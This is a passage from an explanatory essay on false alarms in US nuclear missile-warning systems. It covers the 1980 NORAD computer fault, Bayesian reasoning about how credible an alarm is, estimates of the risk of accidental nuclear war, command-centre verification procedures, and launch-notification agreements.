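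| 32 to 33 minutes | No threat | The Pentagon closed its conference and SAC ended its alert |

The report that 220 missiles had already landed was the easiest to disprove, because people would have noticed that many nuclear explosions. Within minutes, officers at the command posts had other reasons for doubt. No satellite or radar had detected anything, the reported numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different posts were receiving reports of different attacks.

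Some reactions continued anyway. The president's airborne command post taxied into position, and the Pentagon's watch officer held it there, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) forwarded to Brown. The conference had triggered the departure of the Pacific Command's equivalent aircraft. Nobody stopped it, and it took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

The fault was in a NORAD minicomputer that put the warning computers' results into messages for other command posts. A faulty chip randomly replaced some of the zeros in these messages with twos, so each post could receive different numbers. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and did not show the errors, and NORAD had no display of the messages it was sending.

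On 6 June engineers ran another test on live equipment, this time to find the cause of the false alarm three days earlier. They ran the computers in the same configuration and reproduced the error, and SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles. Programmers had installed software to catch the fault, but it didn't detect the error immediately, and SAC crews started their engines again. NORAD reported within minutes that it had no confidence in the displays, and SAC ended its alert 17 minutes after the first false numbers appeared.

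Investigators concluded that a 46-cent chip was responsible, which fits the random twos and the repeat on 6 June, although National Security Archive documents show that by July NORAD had been unable to make the suspected chip fail again. Several laboratories ruled out tarnish on the chip's pins as a cause. But a bad chip could cause an alarm only because of the message format and because, as GAO found, the software didn't adequately check outgoing warnings.

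Another popular story probably has the wrong date. Robert Gates, a former White House official, writes in his memoir that Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski planned to telephone Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates blames exercise tapes, which suggests the calls came in November 1979, the date IPS uses. Kimball (2019), in another version of the same article, dates the call to 3 June 1980.

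The June alarm fits better than the November one. It began shortly before three in the morning, and the figure of 2,200 contains only twos and zeros, whereas the screens in November showed 1,400 missiles. The first figure, 250, fits neither alarm. According to the National Security Archive, Odom also wrote that he had monitored the conference call on 3 June and found it "eerie".

### What engineers changed, and what they could not

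After 6 June, NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. This avoided the faulty minicomputer, but the staff lost some displays that helped them analyse an attack in detail. The command posts also kept a voice line open to each other so that officers could quickly identify a false display.

In the longer term, NORAD replaced the blank attack warnings with ordinary communications tests that had no space for missile numbers. It added a display of everything it sent to other posts and an alarm that sounded whenever a real warning message went out. According to GAO, NORAD's commander also had to release every outgoing warning from then on.

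Engineers also added a cyclic redundancy check, a number that a computer calculates from a message and sends with it. The receiving computer repeats the calculation, and a different result shows that something has changed on the way. The check should catch a zero that becomes a two after the first calculation, but it will miss an earlier change because the number will match the false message. The first calculation therefore has to happen before the message reaches equipment that might corrupt it. NORAD also added programs that followed each warning through the whole preparation process and compared the result with the original data.

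SAC also changed its response. Its duty officer had previously alerted the bomber crews on any indication of an attack. Under the new rule, described in *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), SAC would wait for NORAD to express some confidence in its system or for data directly from the sensors. Waiting is risky because a missile from a nearby submarine leaves bombers only a few minutes to escape. Hart and Goldwater defended SAC's decision to start the engines on 3 June for that reason, and pointed out that sending the bombers to attack would have required many further steps.

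Direct sensor data were available because the satellites and the newer coastal radars already sent their results straight to all four main command posts. Data from BMEWS and the remaining sensors reached the other three posts only through NORAD. If SAC's screen showed missiles as detected by BMEWS, SAC could compare them with the satellite data but had no direct feed from the BMEWS radars.

The alarms of 1961, November 1979 and June 1980 came from faults outside the sensors, so better sensors would not have prevented them. In 1979 and 1980 the sensors correctly detected no attack, and other equipment produced the false reports. In 1961 the radars were working, but SAC had lost contact with them. Separate lines, a test facility with no connection to the live system, and checks on outgoing messages dealt with these faults more directly.

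Sensors, though, cause far more of the everyday false indications. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences held in the 18 months to June 1980 about real phenomena that sensors had picked up or changes to the sensors themselves. NORAD estimated that computers or communications equipment generated false information only two or three times a year. But these errors caused two of the four alarms in 1979 and 1980 that led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior officers. The falling rocket body and the Soviet training launch caused the other two.

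GAO called the failures of November 1979 and June 1980 preventable, but warned that sensors could again report launches wrongly because designers cannot allow for every exception. A filter that prevents false reports caused by the Moon does not prevent those caused by a rocket body, and a training launch looks like an attack at first because it begins the same way.

Investigators disagreed about how serious the alarms had been. Hart and Goldwater insisted that the United States had not been close to starting a nuclear war in June 1980, because people had evaluated the data correctly. GAO testified five years later that the false warnings had brought US forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These judgements concern different dangers, because a force can react too early by launching aircraft or moving bombers without being near an order to attack. GAO (1985) reported that false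 events were still occurring despite repairs, that the system still used incompatible computers, and that its central command post would not have an uninterruptible power supply until November 1985.

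## If the alarm sounds, how likely is it to be true?

No country has fired nuclear missiles at the United States or Russia, so every alarm of such an attack has been false. An officer who receives a new alarm can't assume that it is false too. How likely it is to be true depends on the quality of the sensor and on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded, which statisticians call the base rate or prior probability.

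When an event is rare, even a very good sensor gives mostly false alarms. *The False Alarm Conundrum* uses the example of a watch that checks its wearer's heartbeat. Apple claims the watch identifies 97% of people with a certain irregular rhythm, and the article assumes it also gives a false alarm for 1% of everyone else. If one wearer in 1,000 has the condition, then among 100,000 wearers the watch correctly alerts 97 and wrongly alerts 999, so only about 9% of its alerts are true.

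### One alarm, then two

The same arithmetic applies to missile warning. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, and that an infrared satellite detects 99% of attacks but gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. A million days (about 2,700 years) would include one attack on average, which the satellite would almost certainly detect, and about 1,000 false alarms. An alarm therefore has about a 0.1% chance of being true.

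Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a form that makes it easy to add more evidence:

odds of attack after the alarm = odds before × P(alarm | attack) / P(alarm | no attack)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the alarm points to an attack. Here it is 0.99 / 0.001 = 990. The odds of an attack were about one to a million before the alarm, so they are about one to 1,010 after it. Although the alarm raises the odds almost a thousandfold, an attack is still very unlikely.

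Suppose a radar of the same quality also reports missiles. If the radar's errors are independent of the satellite's, the officer can multiply the odds by 990 again, which raises the chance of an attack to about 50%.

The chance of an attack is much lower if the two sensors share a cause of error. Suppose one in ten of the satellite's false alarms also triggers the radar. The radar's likelihood ratio is then only 0.99 / 0.1 = 9.9, and the chance of an attack is about 1%. Adding more sensors won't help if the shared cause triggers them all. Shared false alarms would still happen on one day in 10,000 and attacks on one day in a million, so there would be a hundred shared false alarms for every attack. If all the sensors' errors were independent, a third sensor would raise the chance of an attack from 50% to 99.9%.

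A single event can lead sensors that rely on different physics to contribute to the same false alarm. In *False Alarms, True Dangers*, Barrett lists training exercises among the events that one country might mistake for an attack. A missile fired in an exercise has a hot exhaust and returns a radar echo, so a satellite and a radar can both correctly detect a missile even though there is no attack.

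The likelihood that an alarm is true also depends on what it reports. In *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a thesis written at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Marsh (1985) argues that a report of many missiles is easier to judge than a report of one, because a massive launch strongly suggests a real attack. A large number of missiles is reasonable evidence against sunlight or a satellite fragment as the cause, but poor evidence against test data or a computer fault, since the false displays of 1979 and 1980 showed hundreds or thousands of missiles.

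Base rates matter for reports of explosions too. In the early 1970s, when France and China were still testing bombs in the atmosphere, a double flash had a good chance of being a nuclear test. No country has tested a bomb in the atmosphere since 1980, so anyone judging an identical signal today would start from a much lower probability.

### What a crisis changes

Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day rises to one in 1,000 during a crisis. A single satellite alarm now means about a 50% chance of attack, although the satellite and its signal haven't changed.

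| Evidence | Chance of attack on an ordinary day | Chance of attack in the crisis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite alarm only | 0.1% | 50% |
| Satellite alarm, but the radar is silent when it should have detected missiles | 0.001% | 1% |
| Both alarms, with independent errors | 50% | 99.9% |
| Both alarms, if 1 in 100 of the satellite's false alarms also triggers the radar | 9% | 99% |
| Both alarms, if 1 in 10 also triggers the radar | 1% | 91% |

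An officer has to start from the probability he or she believes, which may be wrong in a way the sensor data can't reveal. If intelligence staff have misread the other side and the true chance is still one in a million, two alarms with a shared cause will seem 91% likely to be true when the right figure is 1%.

Officers don't normally do this calculation, but NORAD's rules had a similar effect. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) quotes Bruce Blair, a specialist on nuclear command, who wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence. Positive indications from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment. In a crisis, the intelligence indication could stay positive for weeks, and a false alarm from one sensor during that time would have been enough to produce a high-confidence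 assessment. In the example, that alarm justifies only 50% confidence, even if the intelligence is right.

Blair also reported that NORAD was prepared to treat the unexplained loss of a sensor during a crisis as a positive indication of an attack, because saboteurs might have caused it. Under that rule, a power failure that disabled a sensor during a crisis could have counted as evidence of an attack.

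Errors may also become more common in a crisis. Johns Hopkins APL's *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System* describes many moments in the Cuban missile crisis that could have led to nuclear war, some because of incomplete information and others because of missteps or inappropriate action by subordinates. According to the National Security Archive's summary, Scott Sagan argues that officials might have launched bombers "or worse" if one of the alarms of 1979 and 1980 had coincided with a Soviet missile test or if political tension had been high.

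### How often NORAD had to ask

The invented false alarm rate of one day in 1,000 can be compared with real figures. Marsh obtained from NORAD the number of conferences it called from 1977 to 1983.

| Year | Routine conferences | Conferences to evaluate a possible threat | Threat assessment conferences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
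| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |
| Total | 17,796 | 999 | 6 |

The six threat assessment conferences averaged one every 426 days. If the satellite in the example gave false alarms that often, the chance that a single alarm on an ordinary day was true would fall from 0.1% to about 0.04%. NORAD called a conference to evaluate a possible threat about every two and a half days. These conferences were so common that one would multiply the odds that an attack was under way by only about 2.5. When Marsh wrote, NORAD had never held a conference at the highest level, a missile attack conference with the president.

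Most of these conferences were not about false alarms, which Marsh defines as displays that show missiles heading for defended territory when there is no such attack. NORAD also held conferences about natural phenomena, changes to sensors and foreign test launches, even when intelligence had announced a test in advance.

The sixfold rise in evaluation conferences therefore doesn't show that the system became less reliable. Marsh attributes it to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria from the Joint Chiefs for calling a conference. The zeros after 1980 are just as hard to interpret. Marsh credits greater care with ending the false alarms, but also says that NORAD had changed its practice and would probably no longer call a threat assessment conference unless the sensor site confirmed the launch. According to the National Security Archive, Blair wrote that warning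 failures continued after 1980 but didn't lead to alerts.

Marsh is also wrong to write that in all six threat conferences the sensor site had no indication of a launch. Sensors detected both the falling rocket body of 1979 and the Soviet training launch of 1980.

NORAD has chosen not to release its false alarm rates since the mid-1980s, as Barrett and colleagues point out, so the lack of later reports is not evidence that the alarms stopped. A likely reason is that the rates would help an adversary work out how sensitive the system is.

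The best recent source is a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, which took over the nuclear mission from SAC. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) examines the released copy, from which censors removed the performance measures. According to the instruction, the rate of false or "anomalous" reports can be adjusted, but the potential for them "can never be eliminated".

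Commanders who face short-range missiles accept more false reports in order to get the fastest possible warning, while warnings of an attack on North America are supposed to be unambiguous. The same satellites supply both kinds of warning, so an alarm from the same sensor can be stronger or weaker evidence depending on the rules for releasing it.

Hayes adds that crews at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado typically handle six to 20 missiles in a quiet shift, and that recent wars have involved hundreds in a day. These figures count real launches, so they don't give a false alarm rate, but they show how many more events the system now has to sort.

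### From false alarms to accidental war

Several researchers have used the NORAD counts to estimate how often a false alarm might start a war. Marsh rounded the record to one false alarm a year. She reasoned that if a president were willing to launch on a warning from one kind of sensor, the wait for an accidental war could be as short as a year. It would probably be longer, because the alarm would have to last long enough to convince the president.

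Marsh then considered a president who launches only when satellites and radars agree. An intercontinental missile flies for 30 minutes, and carrying out a launch order takes at least three, so two false alarms must start within 27 minutes of each other to overlap for long enough. If alarms arrive at random, once a year on average, the chance that the next one comes within 27 minutes is 27 / 525,600, or 0.000051. She took the inverse and got an expected wait of 19,467 years.

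Some of Marsh's simplifications make this figure too low. She counted two false alarms from the same kind of sensor as if they came from different kinds, and her calculation doesn't require the two to agree on where the missiles came from. But the result depends on the alarms being independent. If one false alarm in ten affected both kinds of sensor, a double false alarm would occur about once in ten years, and even if only one in 1,000 did, it would occur about once in 1,000 years. Six conferences are far too few to measure how often sensors fail together, so we can't tell from Marsh's data which figure is closest to the truth.

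Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) argued in *Accidental Nuclear War* that a serious crisis would push both superpowers into launch on warning, because missiles with short flight times left almost no time to check an alarm. They concluded that a lengthy crisis would then have about a 50% chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack.

Such a high figure is possible if the model starts from the frequent evaluation conferences and asks how many would remain unresolved when time ran out. If the time needed to resolve an alarm follows an exponential distribution with average y, the chance that it is still unresolved after a decision time w is

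P(unresolved) = e^(−w/y)

At the 1983 rate, a 30-day crisis would include about 21 evaluation conferences. If each had a one-in-30 chance of remaining unresolved past the deadline, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one did. Based on the six threat assessment conferences, the chance of at least one such conference in 30 days is about 7%.

Marsh had already objected to this approach when Sennott and Crissey used it in an earlier study. She argued that they had counted ordinary evaluation conferences as false alarms and treated retaliation as automatic once time ran out, although people check the data at every step. Her criticism is fair for peacetime but weaker for a crisis in which commanders have decided to launch on a warning from one kind of sensor. Wallace and colleagues estimated only what would happen during a crisis, so their 50% is not an annual risk of war.

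Barrett and colleagues estimated the annual risk that the United States or Russia would launch by mistake. They drew a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that could lead to such a launch, and ran 10,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. They used the NORAD counts for both countries and assumed that a crisis like that of 1962 would most likely occur once in 50 years and last 13 to 30 days. In their model, a mistaken launch required two kinds of sensor to agree in calm periods, but one unresolved alarm could be enough during a crisis.

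| Assumption about leaders | Median annual chance | Mean | Range of 90% of results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They might believe an alarm at any time | 0.9% | 2% | 0.02% to 7% |
| They would believe one only in a crisis | 0.3% | 1% | 0.001% to 5% |

The top of the second range is 5,000 times the bottom. Much of this uncertainty arises because there is hardly any evidence about how likely a leader would be to order a launch. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one case in which a leader had explicitly considered a nuclear response to a false alarm, the Norwegian rocket of 1995. They start by treating every probability of launch from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then adjust for each case that ended without a launch. After one such case, the average chance of a launch next time is one in three.

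The history of the 1995 alarm is therefore very important. Podvig (2025), a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, argues that such incidents can be understood only in the context of Soviet and Russian doctrine and command procedures. If those procedures made a launch much less likely than popular accounts suggest, one in three is far too high.

Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that some of their inputs are probably too high and that the model omits many possible failures, which would make the total too low. They compare their median with a rough estimate by the engineer Martin Hellman, who put the failure rate of nuclear deterrence from all causes at about 1% a year. The agreement supports their estimate less than it seems to, because they took their crisis frequency from Hellman and his figure also covers deliberate war.

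The model is more useful for comparing causes and remedies. In the model, ordinary false alarms reached the level of a presidential decision about once in 100 years, and terrorist nuclear explosions mistaken for an attack by the other country reached it about once in 1,700 years. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median annual risk of mistaken launch would drop from 0.9% to 0.3%. *A model for the probability of nuclear war* (Baum, De Neufville and Barrett, 2018) later described a wider range of ways nuclear war could start, but gave no overall probability because that would take more analysis than one paper could provide.

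### Why nobody can measure the starting probability

NORAD can count its false alarms, and it can use countries' regular missile tests to check how well its sensors detect missiles. But it can't measure the chance of an attack from past cases, because there have been none.

A long peace puts only a loose upper limit on the risk. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without an accidental nuclear war rule out, with 95% confidence, an annual probability above 8%. By the same formula, 50 years would lower the limit only to about 6%. Showing that the daily chance is no more than one in a million would take about three million days, or 8,200 years, without an attack, with the risk constant throughout. But the risk changes with leaders, weapons and disputes, so a period without an attack is weak evidence about the risk in the next period.

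Expert opinion doesn't solve the problem. Senator Richard Lugar asked national security experts for the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. The most common answer was 5%, but only 23% gave it, and Barrett and colleagues suspect that the survey's design raised the answers. Published estimates may also leave out the relevant kind of attack. *What Are the Odds* (2018) assesses three routes to nuclear war, including retaliation against an attack that never happened. It excludes a deliberate surprise attack outside a crisis, which is what an alarm on a quiet day would appear to report.

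The risk models give a rough idea of how much this uncertainty matters, because a mistaken Russian launch would be a real attack on the United States. If half of the mistaken launches in the model of Barrett and colleagues came from Russia, the average daily chance of an attack from this cause alone would be between about one in 3.7 million and one in 10,000 across their 90% range. A single alarm from the satellite in the example would then have between a 0.03% and a 9% chance of being true.

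A commander can work backwards from the confidence a decision requires instead of choosing a starting probability. To be 99% sure of an attack after independent alarms from a satellite and a radar, the commander must already have put the chance of an attack that day at one in 9,900 or higher. If one in ten of the satellite's false alarms coincides with a false alarm from the radar, the starting chance must be at least one in 100. With only one alarm, it must be at least about one in eleven.

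## How do command centres check a machine's report?

Crews in a command centre check an alarm by following written procedures, because they can't look up the chance of an attack that day. The most detailed public example is SI 534-16, the 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command that Hayes analysed. The command released it in 2018 with parts censored. Newer rules may have replaced it, but its main structure probably survives. A later directive from the U.S. Space Force (2022) assigns missile warning and NUDET detection to the same units, within the same warning system.

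### Speed or certainty

The instruction requires strategic warning, which concerns attacks on North America, to be "unambiguous". Theatre warning, which covers shorter-range missiles fired at US forces and allies abroad, puts speed first. Theatre commanders call this "assured" warning, which is confusing because the policy accepts more false reports. A theatre report gives the estimated time and place of impact, and people use it mainly to take cover. If the report is wrong, they have usually lost only a few minutes in a shelter.

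The two kinds of warning travel over separate networks but share satellites and a control station at Buckley, so a fault in either could affect both. Crews also classify each missile by type, which determines how forces respond. A wrong type counts as an error only if it remains in the final report, so crews can send a quick first report and correct it later.

Hayes worries about how closely the two systems are connected. He argues that the loosely linked regional commands of the 1980s could contain a mistake, but that today's centralised system could spread and amplify it within minutes. He infers this from the system's design and gives no case in which a false theatre report caused a strategic alarm. He also objects to the word "unambiguous", because real warning data are often degraded. A crew required to resolve an ambiguity before reporting an attack may not get enough data in time.

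### From the operator to the conference

The voice procedures that Hayes quotes are for theatre warning. A ground station processes the satellite data, and an operator decides whether to release a report. In peacetime the operator must take two separate actions to send it, such as pressing the release button twice. One person can do both, so the rule guards against accidental release but doesn't provide a second opinion. In a crisis or war, when people are most likely to believe an accidental report, the site commander may reduce the requirement to a single action.

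The first unit to detect the missile then opens a telephone conference. Its operator reports whether there was one launch or several, the nearest country and, where local rules require it, the areas at risk. In an exercise, the operator must first say the word "exercise" three times. This is a sensible precaution after the simulated attack of November 1979, but it protects only the voice report, not the data on the screens.

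Next, the operator polls the participants, calling on each in turn to acknowledge the report. If someone doesn't answer, the operator says "Nothing Heard" and moves on, and staff normally try the missing participant on another line. Participants may leave early if they have more urgent work. Polling shows who has received the report, but the operator doesn't ask whether they believe it.

A declassified U.S. Department of Defense transcript of a different kind of call, an air threat conference, shows how such calls go. The Pentagon's command centre asks participants to stand by and polls the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs twice before asking NORAD, "what is the situation?"

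The Missile Warning Center judges whether a theatre report is true. It listens to the same conference and compares all the available information. It summarises the event for the participants, describes the worst case and identifies any data it knows to be false. Then it polls the main recipients again. For an attack on North America, a NORAD team called the Missile and Space Domain compares the reports and makes a recommendation to NORAD's commander, who assesses the attack.

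Computers between the sensors and the command centres have to delete duplicate messages. Each sensor message travels over a fast line and also over a slower one meant to survive an attack, so one missile might look like two if the second copy isn't deleted. Crews can also report one missile twice by releasing it under two track numbers. If they do, they must cancel one of the messages at once and confirm the real missile by voice.

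### Withdrawing a false report

If a unit has reported a missile that doesn't exist, it must immediately cancel the report through the data network and reopen the conference to announce the cancellation. Using both channels makes sense because someone who has left the conference may still see the data message. But a cancellation can't undo what people did in the meantime, such as sending up aircraft.

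If a system fault keeps producing false reports faster than crews can cancel them, the unit must stop sending them, if necessary by disabling its distribution equipment until someone fixes the fault. NORAD could have used such a rule on 6 June 1980, when false missile counts kept reaching other command posts while staff searched for the source.

Disabling a channel is dangerous if a real attack follows. Hart and Goldwater raised this problem after the alarms of June 1980, because some confusion followed even after officers knew the data were false. They asked whether those officers could have handled a real attack that began during the errors, and whether any checklist could cover every such combination. The instruction partly addresses this problem with backup control stations, and with voice reports for when data lines fail. Theatre units must also report the cause and likely repair time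 of any outage they expect to last more than two minutes, which makes it much less alarming than an unexplained silence like SAC's in 1961.

### Waiting for the second kind of sensor

For attacks on North America, the main check is dual phenomenology, which here means detection by both an infrared satellite and a radar. Strategic Command rates each type of system by how much of the area where a threat might appear it can cover: green for at least 75%, yellow for 25% to just under 75%, and red for less than 25%. The rating helps commanders interpret the lack of a radar echo, which is good evidence against an attack if radar coverage is green. If coverage is red, the missiles may be outside the area the radars cover.

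The instruction also calls for "stereo" coverage, in which two satellites see the same missile from different angles. This locates the missile more accurately and should help to rule out sunlight reflected towards only one satellite. Both satellites measure infrared light, so stereo coverage isn't dual phenomenology, and a hot object that isn't an attacking missile could cause the same error in both.

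The second kind of evidence also takes time to arrive. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) reconstructs the American response to a Russian attack with land-based missiles.

| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the missile's exhaust |
| 4 | Warning crews report no, medium or high confidence in a threat |
| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff notify the president and call advisers |
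| 9 to 10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles |
| 10 to 17 | The president considers the options |
| 17 to 17.5 | The president gives an order and proves his or her identity with a code |
| 18 to 20 | The Pentagon sends the launch order |
| 22 to 27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

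On this timeline, an alarm can reach the president without dual phenomenology, because a satellite detection can be enough for medium confidence. The briefing may be over before any radar could confirm the detection. If the radars detect the missiles at minute 15, the president has about two minutes left to weigh their evidence. The president can also use that time to call off the response if the radars should have detected something by then and haven't.

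A NUDET report comes too late to prevent a mistaken launch in this case, because the American missiles leave before the first Russian warheads are due to explode. But if Russia also fired missiles from submarines near the coast at the same time as its land-based missiles, the first explosions might occur 10 to 15 minutes after launch and confirm the attack before minute 17. They might also destroy Washington before the president had decided.

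### Who assesses an explosion

When American satellites detect a possible nuclear explosion, a ground system processes the data and sends a report to strategic warning users and to AFTAC. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Space-Based Segment of the U.S. Nuclear Detonation Detection System* (2018), the Pentagon requires the satellites to detect, identify, locate, characterise and report nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space. A commander still has to decide whether an explosion was part of an attack, which isn't one of the satellites' required tasks.

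The location of a reported attack or explosion determines which commander is responsible. NORAD's commander assesses attacks on North America, and the head of Strategic Command assesses explosions above the atmosphere. Regional commanders report on attacks in their own areas. If one of them can't make an assessment, Strategic Command takes over.

The instruction requires a separate assessment of every NUDET, even if commanders have already assessed earlier missiles or explosions as an attack. This is a useful safeguard because people are more willing to believe a report after a first real explosion, but the next report could still result from a sensor error, an accident with an American weapon or an attack by a different country. If commanders applied their first assessment to all later reports, they could greatly overestimate the size of an attack or blame the wrong state.

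### The conferences that lead to the president

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, American officers assessed an alarm through a series of conferences, the lowest of which was the missile display conference. While the Pentagon connected the command posts, NORAD's command director called the sensor sites to ask what they had seen, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The conference ended when NORAD's commander decided whether the data indicated a threat to North America.

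If a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who could order early steps to protect the forces. Under White House arrangements of February 1977, a medium or high assessment from NORAD would immediately turn this conference into a missile attack conference. The National Security Archive explains that the most senior participant then decided whether to bring in the president.

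This could be fast. When the Soviet training launch of March 1980 led to a threat assessment conference, Odom was on the line within a minute. The conference ended after five minutes, once officers had tracked the missiles far enough to determine that they would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east. Nobody had to work out why the Soviet Union had fired them. The false report of October 1979 had left less time for tracking, because Odom believed that a missile would strike in about five minutes.

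Calling a conference can have side effects. On 3 June 1980 the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference partly to end the incident, by making sure everyone knew there was no attack. But the call also made the Pacific Command's airborne command post take off.

The conferences also depended on people answering the telephone. After an exercise on 12 May 1977, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Exercise IVORY ITEM* (1977) noted that a speaker or extension telephone left off the hook could spoil the secure line. Blair later wrote that senior advisers sometimes failed to join in time, in exercises and real events. Those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views. The head of Strategic Command might skip the formal conference and call the president's mobile phone. The check can therefore be less thorough than the list of participants suggests.

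Defense Secretary Harold Brown was more confident in his 1980 memorandum to President Carter. According to Time's summary, he accepted that the automated parts of the system would sometimes mislead, but saw no chance that anyone would take irreversible action on ambiguous computer data. Officers recognised the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 as false, which gives his view some support. His assurance doesn't cover false data that look unambiguous, such as a realistic test scenario that appears on the screens while real sensors are also reporting something.

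### China and Russia

China now has the equipment for dual phenomenology. In December 2025 the US Department of Defense assessed that China uses large radars and infrared satellites to detect incoming missiles, so that it can strike back before the first warhead explodes. But *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) concludes that China probably doesn't require both kinds of sensor to detect an attack before it launches its own missiles.

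Chinese military researchers have studied data fusion, in which a program combines measurements from several sensors into one verdict. Suppose a satellite gives an object a score of 0.95 for resembling a missile and a radar gives it 0.45. A program that averages the scores and reports an attack above 0.6 would raise an alarm, because the average is 0.70. A commander who required each score to exceed 0.6 would not raise one. Fusion can reduce noise and keep the system working if a sensor fails, but a commander who sees only the combined score can't tell that the radar's score was low.

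Richter and Tom also point to a preference for speed. Officials praised a director at a Rocket Force research academy for removing security measures that slowed command and control. An earlier review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that the writers worried mainly about missed events, while American military analysts were more concerned about false alarms.

This evidence is indirect. Technical journals publish technical solutions and are unlikely to print the rules for a nuclear launch. American ground stations also combine data before sending a report, so research on fusion doesn't show that Chinese officers ignore the individual sensors. Richter and Tom acknowledge that they can't be highly confident. They would see a sign of dual phenomenology if fused results were only advisory, if separate programs assessed each type of sensor, or if Chinese leaders spoke more about false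 alarms.

In 2021, a writer in the Chinese military newspaper PLA Daily cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automatic retaliation. In November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment does not specify how much evidence the decision-maker should have.

Even less is public about Russia's procedures. Its nuclear doctrine allows a response to reliable information that someone has launched ballistic missiles at Russia or its allies, but doesn't specify which sensors must supply that information. The 1983 alarm came from satellites, and the 1995 alarm, which reached President Yeltsin, came from radars. If the usual account of 1995 is correct, one kind of sensor was enough to bring in the president, but that doesn't mean one would have been enough for a launch.

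### Evidence from outside the sensors

Intelligence can give an earlier indication of an attack than any satellite. SI 534-16 includes in strategic warning any notice, probably from intelligence sources, that hostilities may be imminent, even hours or days before they start. An alarm is more credible if preparations for war have been detected. If none have been detected, it is only moderately less credible, because a country planning a surprise attack would try to hide them.

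Command centres also consider the size of the reported attack. During the Cold War, a single missile would have been a strange way to start a war, because it would have left thousands of American weapons ready to respond. This reasoning is weaker for North Korea, which has far fewer missiles. A single warhead aimed at a capital could also be the start of a larger attack. A report of only a few missiles therefore makes a deliberate Russian attack less likely, but it doesn't rule out an accident or an attack by someone else.

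Another state can sometimes explain what the sensors have detected. Under a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union had to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects that could create a risk of nuclear war. They also had to report any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion. A protocol signed in 1976 added a procedure for urgent messages, called NUCFLASH. According to the National Security Archive, it may have remained entirely secret until the Carter library released it in 2013.

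A denial during an alarm is weak evidence, because an attacker would also deny an attack. Notice before a launch is more useful, because officers can compare the missile with the date, launch area and impact area they were given. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the 1971 agreement required advance notice only for launches that went beyond a country's own territory toward the other party. The Soviet training missiles of March 1980 landed on Soviet territory, in Kamchatka, so the rule probably didn't cover them, even though one of them caused a threat assessment conference.

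A 1988 agreement closed that gap by requiring at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, wherever it is going. Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in each capital exchange the notices over a link separate from the leaders' hotline. The centres can also pass on urgent explanations, though they aren't meant to manage crises. When US forces went on high alert after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American centre told its Russian counterpart that the alert was not directed at Russia, according to the U.S. State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)*.

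The 1988 launch notification agreement has outlasted New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the treaty ended on 5 February 2026 without a successor. That day, a Russian military analyst argued in TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* that the two countries should keep exchanging launch notices. A month later, Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, told RIA Novosti that the 1988 agreement was working.

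Extending the practice to other countries has been harder. In August 2026 the United States and 40 other states asked the rest of the world to give at least a day's notice of long-range missile and space launches, RT reported. Russia's foreign ministry dismissed the proposal as unrealistic and muddled, according to Lenta.ru. China isn't a party to the 1971 or the 1988 agreement.

Launch notices also have to reach the people watching the screens, and Norway's 1995 notice apparently never did. Notices can't identify a real attack, because an attacker would either give no notice or describe the launch as a test.

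### Postponing the decision

All these checks would be easier if the president didn't have to decide before the first explosion. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to gain time, called "decide under attack", based on an idea from James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD. After a warning, the president could order some or all of the nuclear forces to carry out a strike later. The president would cancel the order if the warning proved false, but the order would stand if the president died or lost contact with the forces.

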